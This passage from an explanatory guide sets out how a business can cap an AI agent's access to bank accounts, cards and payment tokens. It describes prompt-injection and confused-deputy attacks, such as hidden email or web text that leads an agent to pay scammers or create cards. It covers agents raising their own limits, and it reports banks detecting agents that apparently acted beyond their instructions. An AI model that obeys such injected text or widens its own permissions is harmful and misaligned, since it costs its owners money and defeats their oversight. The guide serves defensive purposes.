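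Listing a biller is easier before its first debit. Citibank advises businesses that collect by ACH to ask customers whether they use a filter and, if so, to give them the business's ID. The customer must copy the ID exactly, because Chase's system is case-sensitive. Adding a biller at Chase affects only future debits, so the customer has to ask the biller to resubmit any debit that Chase has already blocked.

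### One ID for many merchants

A company ID does not always identify a single seller. Stripe collects ACH debits for all the businesses that use it under two IDs. If the accounting vendor collects through Stripe, the owner has to list Stripe's IDs. At a bank that ignores the company name, the filter will then also admit debits for any other Stripe merchant that has the account number, and a deceived agent could give the number to one of them.

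A $150 maximum would cap the size of each of these debits, and a monthly frequency rule would cap how many get through. But the frequency rule counts all debits under the shared ID, so it would also block debits from a second legitimate vendor that uses Stripe. The simplest solution is to pay such vendors with a capped virtual card and leave the processor off the list. If a vendor accepts only bank debits, a person can manually review debits from listed payees and compare the amount and description with the order.

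The ID is also not a secret. Stripe publishes its IDs so that customers can give them to their banks, and Citibank notes that some businesses put the ID in the files they send for processing. The payer's bank checks that the ID is on the list, but it relies on the collecting bank's controls to stop senders from using IDs they aren't entitled to use. The owner can reduce the risk by setting a maximum amount for every listed company and keeping little money in the account.

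### Pushes, wires and instant payments

A debit filter does not affect payments the company sends, such as a $900 transfer to a stranger by an agent that can log in to the company's bank account. The owner has to control those by restricting the agent's access or having a person approve outgoing payments.

Other ways of moving money need their own blocks. *Wire Block*, from the US bank Huntington, describes a service that rejects outgoing wires, incoming wires or both. The bank sells a separate block for checks. An owner who has asked for "a block on the account" should confirm which types of payment it covers.

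The two US instant payment networks, RTP and the Federal Reserve's FedNow, carry only payments that the payer sends, as PYMNTS's *Comparing FedNow and the RTP® Network* explains, so a stranger with the account number can't use them to withdraw money. However, PYMNTS also says the money can't be recovered once sent, which makes these networks dangerous if a compromised agent can use them. The networks' own limits are far too high to help a small company. The Clearing House's *Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports that RTP now allows single payments of up to $10 million. FedNow lets banks set lower thresholds on the value and pace of payments for different groups of customers, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service launches new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit*. An owner has to ask the bank what its thresholds are and whether it will lower them.

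RTP also lets a biller send a request for payment, which the payer can accept or decline. Finextra's *RTP network expands request for payment availability* reports The Clearing House's view that this puts the payer in control. That is true when a person reviews the request, but if the agent is allowed to answer, a false request could deceive it into accepting. A debit filter is safer in this respect because it rejects debits from unlisted billers regardless of what the agent decides.

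### A separate account with little money in it

Since a filter leaves these gaps, the owner should also limit the money the agent can reach. The company in the example could open a separate account for the agent's bank payments and keep $400 in it. That would cover the $150 software debit and the $190 the company owes the furniture supplier, and leave $60. The agent would not need the number of any other account.

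| Account | Money kept there | ACH debits | Wires and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's account | $400 | Allow the software vendor up to $150 a month; return the rest | Block |
| Main account | Working funds | Allow known billers, such as the payroll provider, each with a maximum; return the rest | Allow only the kinds the company uses |
| Savings account | Reserves and money for taxes | Block all | Block |

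The full block on the savings account needs no list and no daily review. rely.bank's *Payment Block Services* recommends a full block for business accounts that should have no ACH debits, and a check block for accounts that issue no checks. A company with several accounts can fully block more of them by moving all its legitimate debits to one account.

The owner has to repeat the settings for each account. At J.P. Morgan, for example, someone who wants to remove a payee from several accounts must block it in each one. A new account may start with no protection, so the owner should set up the block or filter before putting money in.

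The $400 limit holds only if the bank refuses payments that exceed the balance. If the account has an overdraft or automatically covers shortfalls from the main account, a compromised agent can spend more than $400. The owner should turn both features off. As with a prepaid card, the agent should not control refills, and a person should review the month's payments before each refill.

### Nacha's fraud-monitoring rules

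Debit filters were designed to stop criminals from pulling money out of accounts. Nacha (2026) says the most serious threats now come from payments that victims are tricked into sending, and it has written new rules for the ACH network in response. The rules took effect in two phases, which Nacha describes in *Risk Management Topics*.

The first phase began on March 20, 2026. It covered every bank that originates ACH payments, businesses and service providers that originated at least 6 million of them in 2023, and banks that received at least 10 million. About 175 receiving banks were in this phase, with roughly 70% of the network's received volume, according to American Banker's *New Nacha fraud rules to take effect in 2026*. The second phase removed the volume thresholds on June 19 (EPayResources, *Payments Industry News*, 2026), so only consumers are now exempt.

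When the toner company's agent arranges an ACH payment to the furniture supplier, the company is the originator, so it must itself have procedures, suited to its risks, that are reasonably intended to identify suspicious payments. It must review those procedures at least once a year. Nacha suggests controls on changes to vendors' payment details. The company could, for example, bar its agent from changing a supplier's account number until a person has called the supplier to confirm the change.

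The procedures must check for payments that are unauthorized or were authorized under "false pretenses", Nacha's term for when someone induces a payment by misrepresenting their identity, their authority to act for someone else, or the ownership of the account that will receive the money. An email that impersonates the furniture supplier and gives the agent new bank details fits this definition. Nacha excludes scams involving fake, nonexistent or poor-quality goods, such as a fake shop that takes money for toner it does not have. Hidden text on a web page that instructs the agent to send money is harder to classify, because it may deceive the agent without misrepresenting who anyone is.

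An owner should not rely on this monitoring to limit what an agent can spend. Nacha acknowledges that checking payments before processing gives the best chance of preventing fraud, but it does not require banks to do so. A bank can follow the rules and still flag the agent's $190 payment to a criminal only after processing it. It can also give less attention to payments it considers low-risk, which may well include $190 to a business. Nacha adds that the rules create no duty to prevent fraud and do not change who is liable for it.

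The rules do even less about pulls, because receiving banks have to monitor incoming credits but not the debits that other companies collect from the banks' customers. The collecting bank can meet the minimum standard for debits by tracking how many are returned and following Nacha's existing screening rules for online debits. Monitoring may still catch a payment that every other control missed, and a receiving bank that becomes suspicious can delay access to the money or return it. But the owner cannot set the threshold or know in advance which payments the bank will question, whereas a filter set to return debits by default rejects the first one from any unlisted company.

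## Giving an agent access to a bank account

Debit filters don't cover payments the agent sends, so the agent's access to the account needs its own limits. Suppose the toner company wants its agent to pay the furniture supplier's $190 invoice by ACH and to check each month that the software vendor has collected the right amount. Both jobs require some access to the company's bank account. The owner could give the agent their own password, create a second login with fewer powers, connect the agent to a feed of account data, or use an interface the bank has built for agents. The last three are forms of delegated access, which means a separate, restricted login or connection to someone else's account.

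| Way in | What the bank can tell apart | What the owner can cap | How the owner ends access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's password | Usually nothing, because the agent looks like the owner | Nothing for the agent alone | Change the password |
| Restricted sub-user | Which login acted, on which account, with which type of payment | Accounts, payment types and a daily dollar amount | Remove the sub-user |
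| Read-only connection | Which company receives the data | Which accounts it covers; it can't make payments | Tell the bank to stop sharing |
| Interface for agents | The agent's requests, separately from the owner's | Varies; sometimes a separate balance with hard limits | Varies; sometimes an off switch |

### The owner's own password

A shared password gives the agent all the owner's powers. At JPMorgan Chase, one login can give access to ACH payments, wires, instant payments and transfers through Zelle, a service for paying individuals. An administrator's login also gives access to the ACH debit block and the tool for adding users, so a compromised agent with that login could undo the account's protections as well as send money. JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) warns that if a login is misused, a customer could lose all the money in the accounts and, for a business,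 any overdraft credit line.

The bank usually can't tell that an agent is involved. Software that uses the customer's phone, internet address and login looks like the customer, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Chris Ward, who runs enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that Truist's own systems would flag them. Unless the bank recognizes the agent, it can't set a lower limit for the agent than for the owner. Its fraud checks may still flag an unusual payment, but a $190 transfer to a stranger isn't very unusual for a small business.

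Under its contract, JPMorgan Chase treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own, accepts no duty to investigate them, and leaves the customer to monitor whether the agent stays within its authority. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announced a similar term, effective November 24, that lets the bank treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. Both banks also reserve the right to block such tools.

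JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* require an AI agent to identify itself at all times, label its traffic, and answer truthfully when asked whether it is human. Agents are easier to supervise when developers follow these rules. The rules offer little protection against a hijacked agent, and none against a thief who has copied the password, because the thief has no reason to follow them.

The owner ends the access by changing the password, which also cuts off any other program or employee using it. If a compromised agent has already changed the password, the owner has to persuade the bank by phone that they are the real customer. JPMorgan Chase can ask a customer for proof of when they withdrew consent, so an owner who cuts off an agent should keep a dated record of doing so.

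### A restricted login for the agent

Business accounts often let an owner create sub-users, which banks designed for bookkeepers and other staff. Chase's *Account Management Services Support and FAQs* describes a tool called Access & Security Manager that limits each user by account, transaction type and daily dollar amount. Each user has a separate ID and password, and the owner can see a report of their activity. If an agent uses one of these logins, the bank may not know that the user is software, but it can tell the agent's payments from the owner's and apply different limits to them.

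According to J.P. Morgan's guide for administrators, a primary administrator adds users, sets their rights for the company and for each account, and chooses their daily limits. Chase's *Access & Security Manager* describes the steps as entering the user's details, selecting an access level under each account, and then adding services and limits. Chase says the "See activity only" level shows balances and transactions. In its help page *Chase* (2026), the bookkeeping company Bench asks clients to set up this kind of view-only user. The same arrangement would suit an agent that only has to check statements.

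For the furniture payment, the toner company's owner could give the agent's login access only to the separate $400 account, allow only ACH payments, and set a daily limit of $200. A compromised agent could then empty the account in two days. The small balance matters more than the daily limit here, because if someone refilled the account every evening, the agent could send $4,200 over 21 business days, more than twice the company's $2,000 monthly budget. The Chase and J.P. Morgan guides mention no monthly limit.

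They don't mention a limit by payee either. The owner should ask whether the bank can restrict a user to recipients an administrator has already saved. Without that restriction, the agent could use its login to send $190 to a scammer instead of the furniture supplier.

Requiring a second person to release each payment would cover part of this gap. Chase's *Save time with Access and Security Manager* describes this feature, called Dual Control, along with approval thresholds. But J.P. Morgan's *How to grant access to your accounts and monitor user activity* notes that Dual Control does not apply to internal transfers, so an agent with access to both the main account and its own could move money between them without approval. The *Dual Authorization User Guide* from Walden Mutual, a smaller US bank, states that dual authorization does not cover its bill payment service, which the bank can only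 switch on or off for each user. The owner in the example avoids both problems by giving the agent access to only one account and no access to bill payment.

A rule requiring two signatures on checks may not apply to online transfers. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) lets any representative who is allowed to make electronic transfers make them alone, even if checks need two signatures.

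### Payees, contact details and password resets

As with card limits and debit filters, the agent must not control its own restrictions. The most direct danger is that it could create users. At Chase, only the primary administrator and "proxy" administrators can do this, according to Chase (2022), and J.P. Morgan's guide allows up to three proxies. The agent should have neither role. At Walden Mutual, an administrator can create and approve a payment alone, so requiring two people would not stop a compromised agent with an administrator's login.

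Wells Fargo calls its sub-users delegates and gives them either "View Only" or "View and Transact" access. Its agreement allows for tools that let one delegate appoint another, so an owner should check whether the agent's login has that power. The bank may also automatically give "View and Transact" access to someone who already uses online banking if the owner makes that person an authorized signer on an account.

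The published guides are less clear about adding payees. A user who may send payments may also be able to enter new recipients. According to J.P. Morgan's guide, Dual Control can cover administrative actions as well as payments, but the owner should ask whether adding a payee counts as an administrative action. The simplest check is for the owner to sign in as the new user before giving the agent the login, and look for options to add a payee or change the email address or phone number. The bank may send alerts and sign-in codes to those contact details, so if the agent can change them, the owner may not hear about the next payment.

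Password resets can let an agent bypass these limits. Many owners will want a purchasing agent to read their email to find invoices, but if the bank sends reset links or codes to the same address, the agent may be able to get into the owner's full account. The owner can avoid this by giving the agent access only to a separate address for invoices, or by using a sign-in method that doesn't rely on email, such as a physical security key. Chase also emails each new user a temporary password, so the owner should register the agent's login with a mailbox that the agent can't read.

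J.P. Morgan also lists a setting called IP Security. If it restricts sign-ins to known internet addresses, as the name suggests, it would help against a thief using a copied password on another computer, but not against a hijacker working through the agent's own machine.

Removing a sub-user is cleaner than changing a shared password, but it may not take effect immediately. Wells Fargo treats a delegate's transactions as authorized, even ones the owner did not want, until the owner has reported the change and the bank has had a reasonable opportunity to act. An owner who suspects a problem with the agent should therefore remove its login online and call the bank without waiting to find out what went wrong.

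### Read-only connections

Budgeting apps faced a similar problem before AI agents did. Data aggregators, which collect account information for other companies' apps, used to ask for a customer's banking password and log in as that customer. This practice, called screen scraping, posed security risks, so banks signed data-sharing agreements with aggregators. JPMorgan signed one of the first in 2018 with Plaid, the largest US aggregator, according to American Banker's *JPMorganChase reaches deal to charge Plaid for customer data*. Meta's personal agent Muse, launched in September 2026, uses Plaid to read balances, transactions and investment holdings.

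Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions* describe how a read-only connection works. The customer proves their identity to the bank, chooses which accounts to share, and authorizes the bank to send data to a named company. The connection can't carry payment instructions, so the agent can't use it to send money even if someone deceives or hijacks the agent. The bank enforces this limit outside the agent's software. Read-only access is enough to check that the software vendor took $150 and not $400.

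The data Wells Fargo may share includes the customer's name, address, phone number, email address, date of birth, balances, transaction history, tax data and income, along with anything else generally available through the bank's website or app. Someone who obtains this data from a compromised agent could learn that the company owes a furniture supplier $190 and write a convincing false invoice for that amount. The personal details could help them impersonate the owner to the bank's call center. If the data includes account numbers, they could also attempt the kind of false debit that a filter is meant to block.

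Once the data has left the bank, the customer can't get it back. Wells Fargo makes the receiving company solely responsible for security and accepts no liability if someone breaches that company's systems. The bank also keeps sharing data until the customer tells it to stop, naming the company and the accounts. Deleting the agent or canceling its subscription does not by itself end the sharing, so a customer who does either should also tell the bank to stop.

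An agent that only needs to watch an account should have read-only access by default. The owner can limit exposure by connecting only the $400 account, whose history shows just a few small payments. Connecting the main account may be worthwhile for an agent that forecasts cash flow, provided that account already has its debit filter. Staff who pay invoices should know that a message quoting a correct past payment doesn't prove who sent it.

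### Interfaces built for agents

A few institutions now offer access designed for agents. In August 2026, the German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to assistants including ChatGPT and Claude. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that these assistants can analyze a portfolio and place trades, but the user must approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. A deceived assistant could still recommend a bad investment, and a careless user could approve it, but the assistant couldn't send the user's money to a thief.

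The US broker Robinhood gives agents more freedom but access to less money. American Banker reports that Robinhood's agent accounts hold funds separately, let customers set hard spending limits and have a one-tap off switch. The toner company has to arrange that separation itself with its $400 account. Under Robinhood's terms, the user bears all the risk of orders the agent places.

Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, listed four things a bank should confirm: that it is dealing with the right human, that the right agent is acting for them, that the agent has permission, and that the customer intended what the agent did. A password can at best help confirm the human's identity. A purpose-built interface can also identify the agent and check its permissions, often using the access token the agent presents. Like card and ACH checks, it can't reliably confirm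 what the customer intended.

Better identification helps banks write separate rules for agents but doesn't show that an agent is trustworthy. Meta and the customer service company Sierra are developing a protocol, nicknamed Poppy, for how a personal agent identifies itself and gets its customer's permission. Ward pointed to an older model, corporate treasury systems, which already give software limited authority to move money and log how it uses that authority. He expects consumer agents to need similar permissions, with banks setting the limits.

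### The banks' restrictions in October and November 2026

Most US accounts do not yet have these interfaces, and in the autumn of 2026 several large banks began blocking the alternatives. On October 13, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank would not let "just any outside agent" in. A spokesperson told Hong that JPMorgan stops agents it detects using customers' banking credentials, but supports data sharing that customers have authorized. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that the finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said the bank was blocking some credential-sharing services that let agents move money. JPMorgan said it was working on a safer form of access.

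Other banks set nearly the same limits. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi bars outside agents from logging in or making transactions but allows read-only sharing with certain providers. Bank of America is limiting agents while it works out who is liable for payments they authorize, and wants a human to approve money leaving an account.

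On October 22, Axios reported that major US banks were detecting unauthorized agents inside customer accounts, according to unnamed sources (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). In most cases customers had consented by sharing their logins, which breaks most banks' rules. Some agents had contacted call centers or appeared to act independently of their instructions. The sources said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, but the bank's spokesperson said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms."

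The report is good evidence that banks are worried, but weaker evidence that agents have disobeyed their owners. Mills reports that many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity, so a bank that sees an odd transfer may not know what the customer asked for. According to EconoTimes, Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Axios did not say that each bank it named had confirmed an incident. Morgan Stanley's statement does not necessarily contradict the sources, since an agent can be unauthorized under the bank's rules without being rogue.

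In November the dispute spread to cards. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that JPMorgan was blocking purchases by agents that customers had given their card numbers. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citi. Stripe was using one-time virtual cards for agents' purchases, although merchants complained that these count as commercial cards and cost more to accept. An owner who plans to give an agent an existing card should therefore check the issuer's policy first, because the agent's purchases may be blocked.

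The banks' security argument is strongest against shared passwords. Some of the wider evidence supports it less well. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance note on a criminal campaign in which three AI agents allegedly breached at least 27 organizations and took more than 600,000 card records. Those agents attacked companies' systems, so a ban on customers' own agents would not have stopped them.

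The banks also have money at stake. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warns that assistants could automatically move household cash from checking accounts, which pay 0.1% on average in the US, to accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. A household with $10,000 would earn at least $330 a year instead of $10, which is a large part of the case for giving agents access to accounts. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. The economist argued that losing these cheap deposits could also affect lending.

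The security risk can be real even if banks also have a commercial motive, and Albu reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions. But the two concerns justify different rules. Fear of theft is a good reason to stop an agent from paying strangers, though a weaker one for stopping it from moving money to the customer's own savings account at another bank, if the first bank can verify who owns that account. Mills found that bank executives recognize that customers will want agents and that the industry needs some compromise.

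A restricted sub-user login is a sound control, but for now the bank may not let an agent use it. JPMorgan objects to agents obtaining customers' banking credentials, and a sub-user's password may well count as such a credential. Its agreement also lets it cut off an agent without notice, which could leave the furniture supplier unpaid. The owner should ask the bank in writing whether software may use the login. If the answer is no, the agent can watch the $400 account through a read-only connection, keep buying supplies by card, and prepare the $190 transfer for a person to enter. Entering transfers by hand takes only minutes for a company that makes a few bank payments a month.

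## Limiting access tokens with OAuth scopes

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The program receives an access token with one or more scopes, which are labels for the kinds of action the token permits. The owner can cancel the token without changing the password. Scopes can be much broader than they sound. For example, one called "payments" may allow a payment of any size to anyone.

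### How an agent gets and uses a token

Suppose the toner company's bank offers an OAuth connection, and the owner wants the agent to use it to pay the furniture supplier's $190 invoice. The connection works in four steps:

1. The agent's software sends the owner's browser to the bank's authorization server, the system that issues tokens, with a list of the scopes it wants.
2. The owner signs in and agrees to the request.
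3. The authorization server issues a token to the agent's software.
4. The agent sends the token with its payment instruction. The bank's payment service checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the instruction.

The owner should complete the second step in a browser that the agent can't control. An agent that can click "approve" in a browser where the owner is already signed in could grant itself any available scope.

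The payment service enforces the scope, so a web page that deceives the agent can't extend what the token permits. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from the payments company Fintoc, gives an example using MCP, an open protocol that connects AI models to outside tools. Fintoc's scopes have two levels, "view" for reading data and "manage" for creating or changing it. If the owner grants only view scopes, the agent's attempts to create a payment fail.

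Neither level sets an amount or a payee. Stripe's restricted keys are not OAuth tokens, but they also lack these limits. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* describes a choice of Read, Write or None for each type of record. An owner can use ordinary permissions to stop an agent from making any payments, but needs a more precise control to let it pay only one invoice.

### Requests that name an amount and a payee

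Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, set out a more precise kind of request. They point out that a scope can express read access to a user's profile, but not a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant. Their standard, also known as RFC 9396, adds a field in which the software describes exactly what it wants to do. A plain request for the furniture payment would contain only this:

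```
scope=payments
```

A detailed request, adapted from an example in the standard, could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "locations": ["https://bank.example/payments"],
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "USD", "amount": "190.00"},
  "creditorName": "Furniture supplier",
  "creditorAccount": {"routing": "000000000", "account": "12345678"},
  "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 1047"
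}
```

The authorization server uses these details to request the owner's consent. It then provides the approved details to the payment service, either inside the token or when the service queries the server about the token. The payment service compares the agent's instruction with the approved details.

| Payment the agent attempts | Token with the "payments" scope | Token with the detailed request |
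|---|---|---|
| $190 to the supplier | Allowed | Allowed |
| $900 to the supplier | Allowed | Refused |
| $190 to a scammer's account | Allowed | Refused |
| A second $190 to the supplier | Allowed | Depends on the bank's rules |

The last row is uncertain because the standard leaves the exact meaning of the fields to each bank. The token in one of the standard's examples lasts an hour. Unless the bank treats the approval as covering only one payment, a compromised agent could pay the supplier several times in that hour.

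The standard requires the authorization server to reject a request with an unknown field or an invalid value, so a misspelled amount field produces an error instead of a token without a limit. Software can also ask for the $190 payment and the broad "payments" scope together. This is riskier because each bank decides how the two combine, and some banks might then permit the $900 payment. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that a service use only one form of request. An owner who sees both on a consent page should ask why the service needs them.

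The agent's software writes the request, so a deceived agent could ask for a token to pay $190 to a scammer. The owner would have to notice that the account number is wrong, even if the name looks right. The bank can't tell whether "Invoice 1047" is genuine. The request also normally passes through the browser, where someone could alter it. Where that matters, the standard requires the software to protect the request, for example by signing it or sending it directly to the authorization server.

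An agent may not be able to use detailed requests at every bank. A bank can publish the names of the request types it accepts. But *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft by an author at Raiffeisen Bank International, notes that the standard has no way to describe what each type contains. Developers have to work that out with each bank separately.

### Consent limits in UK variable recurring payments

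Approving a detailed request for every invoice suits a company that makes a few bank payments a month. For more frequent payments, UK banks support variable recurring payments (VRPs). Plaid's *What are Variable Recurring Payments* describes a VRP as one consent to a series of payments to a single payee. The amounts can vary, and the customer doesn't have to log in to the bank again for each payment. According to Open Banking UK, which publishes the standard, the customer agrees in advance how much can leave the account per day, week, month or year, and when the permission ends. The consent can also cap each payment, according to Open Banking UK's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs*.

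These limits go into a separate consent record at the bank, not into the scope. Open Banking UK's *Variable Recurring Payments API Profile* uses the plain scope "payments" and explains that OAuth scopes have no standard way to enforce, for example, a specified amount on a specified date. According to Danske Bank's *Variable Recurring Payments*, a payment provider first obtains a temporary token, then creates a consent that contains the limits. The provider receives a token for making payments only after the customer confirms the consent.

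A British version of the toner company could consent to payments of up to £200 each, and £2,000 a month, to its furniture supplier. A compromised agent might still pay the supplier £2,000 for furniture nobody wanted, but it couldn't use this consent to pay a scammer. The company should first check which payees its bank allows. Danske Bank, for example, describes VRPs for "sweeping", which means moving money between a customer's own accounts.

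The current standard has two main versions, which rely on limits to different degrees. In Open Banking UK's *VRP Payments with SCA exemption* (2026), the customer authorizes the set-up but not the individual payments, so the limits have to be tight. ("SCA" stands for strong customer authentication, the bank's identity check.) Open Banking UK's *VRP Payments with delegated SCA* (2026) adds an identity check to every payment and links it to the amount and payee, which allows more flexible limits. Those limits are safe only if the agent can't complete the check itself.

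The US company can't use this UK system. Its closest equivalent is a debit filter with a maximum amount and a monthly frequency, which also limits in advance what a single payee can collect.

### Stolen tokens

An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it. If an agent reveals its token, as one did in Okta's test, whoever obtains it can do everything the token allows. Similarly, Stripe warns that someone who obtains a key can take any action the key allows, which may include creating payouts and changing where connected businesses receive theirs.

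A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen access token. Many services issue access tokens that last about an hour, along with a longer-lived "refresh token" that the software exchanges for new ones. The refresh token needs at least as much protection, because a thief who copies it may be able to obtain new access tokens too. According to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a guide to the company's connector for agents, its refresh tokens stop working 14 days after the owner's original approval, however often the software uses them. The owner has to approve the connection again every two weeks, so a forgotten connection expires.

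A service can also bind a token to a cryptographic key that stays on the agent's computer. The agent's software signs each request with the key, and the service rejects any request that has the token but lacks the signature. An OAuth extension called DPoP works this way. Stripe's *API keys* describes a looser form of binding, in which the owner of a Stripe key restricts it to certain internet addresses, networks or countries. Stripe blocks requests from anywhere else and notifies the owner, which may reveal that someone has copied the key.

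When several services share an authorization server, a token with a scope called "read" might give access to both an email account and a file store. Restricting the token to one service prevents this. In the furniture request, the "locations" field limits the token to the bank's payment service.

Finally, the owner can revoke a token, but this may not end all access at once. A service that reads the permissions inside the token without checking with the authorization server may accept a revoked token until it expires. At Stripe, revoking a connector's session affects only the account or organization that the owner is viewing, so an owner with several accounts may have to repeat the step. When an owner replaces a Stripe key, the old key can keep working for up to seven days to avoid interruptions. An owner who suspects theft should choose to have the old key expire immediately.

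Token lifetimes and binding give little protection when the agent is compromised, because they are meant to stop anyone else from using its token. A deceived agent sends its own valid token to the right service from the usual computer, with the right signature. A hijacker who controls the agent's software can make it do the same. When the token expires, the software obtains another. The owner can revoke the token after noticing the problem, but the agent may already have made its payments.

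### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it legitimately holds. Norm Hardy, a computer scientist, named the problem in 1988. In his example, a compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write to a protected folder. A user who had no right to change the billing file in that folder told the compiler to save output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

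An agent that follows instructions hidden in an email is in the same position as the compiler. Extra connections make this worse, because one agent combines their powers. Suppose the toner company's agent can read email through one connection and manage virtual cards through another. An outsider who can email the company but can't create a card on its account could hide an instruction in an email that leads the agent to create one and send the number to a stranger. Neither service has an obvious reason to refuse, because the email service receives an ordinary request to read a message and the card service receives a valid token with a permitted action.

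Mao and colleagues analyze 12 ways a failure in one layer of an agent system can cause harm in another while bypassing the second layer's defenses. They treat those with little direct evidence as more speculative. Stripe and Fintoc advise caution when using their connectors alongside others because of the risk of prompt injection.

The owner therefore has to judge connections together, because a connection meant for one task can come up in another. Anthropic says its model Claude can bring a connected app into a conversation without the user naming it. Users can choose which connectors are active in each conversation, so the owner can switch off the card connector when Claude is reading messages from strangers.

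Using two agents better separates reading email from making payments. One agent reads the email and passes on only the supplier's name, the amount and the invoice number. The other holds the payment connection and never reads the email. Its software should accept only suppliers on a fixed list, because the first agent may have passed on details from a false invoice.

### Privacy.com's connector for Claude

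The card service Privacy has a connector that shows how easily one connection can mix spending with control over limits. Anthropic's *Privacy.com*, the connector's page in Claude's directory, lists ten tools. For the purchasing agent, they fall into these groups:

| What the tools do | Tools | Suggested setting |
|---|---|---|
| Show cards and purchases | list_cards, get_card, list_transactions | Allow |
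| Reveal a card's number, expiry date and security code | get_pan | Allow only if every card on the account is for the agent |
| Stop a card | pause_card, close_card | Allow pausing; block closing, which is permanent |
| Create or reactivate a card, or change its limit | create_card, unpause_card, update_card_spend_limit | Block |
| Rename a card | update_card_memo | Block |

Suppose the owner creates a card with a $200 limit and connects Claude without changing any settings. If a web page then deceives Claude, the $200 limit still applies to each charge, but Claude could use its tools to raise the limit or create another card. According to Privacy's *MCP Server*, an agent can create a card without a spending limit, and can make it "unlocked", meaning that it isn't tied to a single merchant. If the owner paused a suspicious card, the agent could reactivate it.

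*MCP Server* describes a normal OAuth sign-in but mentions no scopes or read-only mode. As documented, the same approval lets an agent read a card's number and change its limit. At Mercury, by contrast, only a person can raise the limit on an agent's card.

Claude's settings can separate these powers. Each tool can be set to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". On Anthropic's plans for organizations, an owner can choose the setting for everyone, and members can't override it. "Blocked" is the right choice for the tools that change limits. According to *Claude*, Hartherz's short guide to these settings, "Needs approval" counts as permission when Claude runs in Auto Mode.

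Claude's software enforces a block outside the language model, so a prompt injection can't make the model bypass it. But Privacy will still accept calls to the blocked tools from other programs. A thief with the connector's token could make those calls, and so could a second agent that the owner had connected to the same account. Claude's settings also don't apply to programs, such as the code editor Cursor, that connect with a Privacy key because they don't support the OAuth sign-in.

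Tool labels can also mislead. A program could reasonably class get_pan as read-only because revealing a card number changes nothing on the account, but anyone with the number can try to spend. The agent can use get_pan on any card it can identify, and list_cards shows them all. If the owner keeps a personal card with a $5,000 limit on the same account, the agent's real limit includes that $5,000.

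The connector accepts one limit and one period for each card, so the owner could choose $200 per transaction or $2,000 per month, but apparently not both. The monthly limit is safer here, unless a person creates a $200 single-use card for each order.

The list of tools may change. Anthropic warns that it doesn't control which tools developers offer and can't verify that they will stay the same. Published descriptions already differ. Scalekit, which also connects agents to Privacy, lists single-use and merchant-locked cards but not unlocked ones. An owner should recheck the settings after any update and block new tools until someone has read what they do.

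Other companies offer less through their connectors. Brex, which provides company cards, has a connector that can show spending limits but can't create, change or delete anything. Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* lets an agent spend, and gives the customer two settings, a monthly limit and approval of each purchase. The owner of any card that an agent can use should ask whether the agent's connection can change such settings.

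### Changing limits through Stripe

Stripe enforces its permissions on its own servers, so they also limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. However, one permission can cover several powers that an owner might want to grant separately. According to Stripe, issuing_card_write covers both creating and updating cards. If the company runs a second agent to freeze suspicious cards, that agent needs this permission, which also lets it remove the $200 cap.

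Changing a cardholder requires a different permission from changing a card. If the monitoring agent can change only cards, an attacker who takes over the agent can't change the cardholder's $2,000 monthly limit. But the agent could still create a card for another cardholder on the account, such as the office manager, so every cardholder needs a limit.

Stripe also lets an owner mark a key as belonging to an agent, which makes some actions wait for a person's approval. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* lists refunds, payouts, outgoing payments and a few other actions under the default rules. The actions that a company can put under these rules don't include creating a card or changing its limit. Stripe's guide to keys includes "account configuration changes" in the defaults, but the detailed list doesn't include card limits. An agent may therefore be able to raise a card's limit without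 a person's approval, even if its key is marked as an agent's.

Stripe's MCP connector is narrower. Its published methods let an agent read cards and cardholders but not create or change them. Some accounts also have methods for creating cards, so the owner should check which methods the agent can use.

Stripe can require a person to review the details in its dashboard before an AI agent sends money, transfers it between balances or makes a refund. This confirmation is separate from the approval settings in Claude or another AI program. The connector uses one tool, stripe_api_write, for many different actions, so an owner who sets the AI program to always allow that tool for creating invoices also allows it for refunds. Stripe can still stop the refund. Adding a recipient doesn't require this confirmation, so the person who approves a payment should check the recipient's account details as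 well as the name.

Stripe announced that from December 2026 its connector will reject secret keys with full account access, as well as restricted keys that the owner hasn't marked for an agent. The change applies only to the connector, so the owner still has to keep secret keys away from the purchasing agent.

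## Setting expense rules and human approvals

Card caps, debit filters and token scopes can limit how much an agent spends and where, but they can't distinguish purchases the company needs from those it doesn't. Companies have the same problem with employees who carry company cards, and handle it with expense rules. Some of these rules block improper payments, while others only help someone find them afterwards.

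### Rules that stop a payment and rules that find it later

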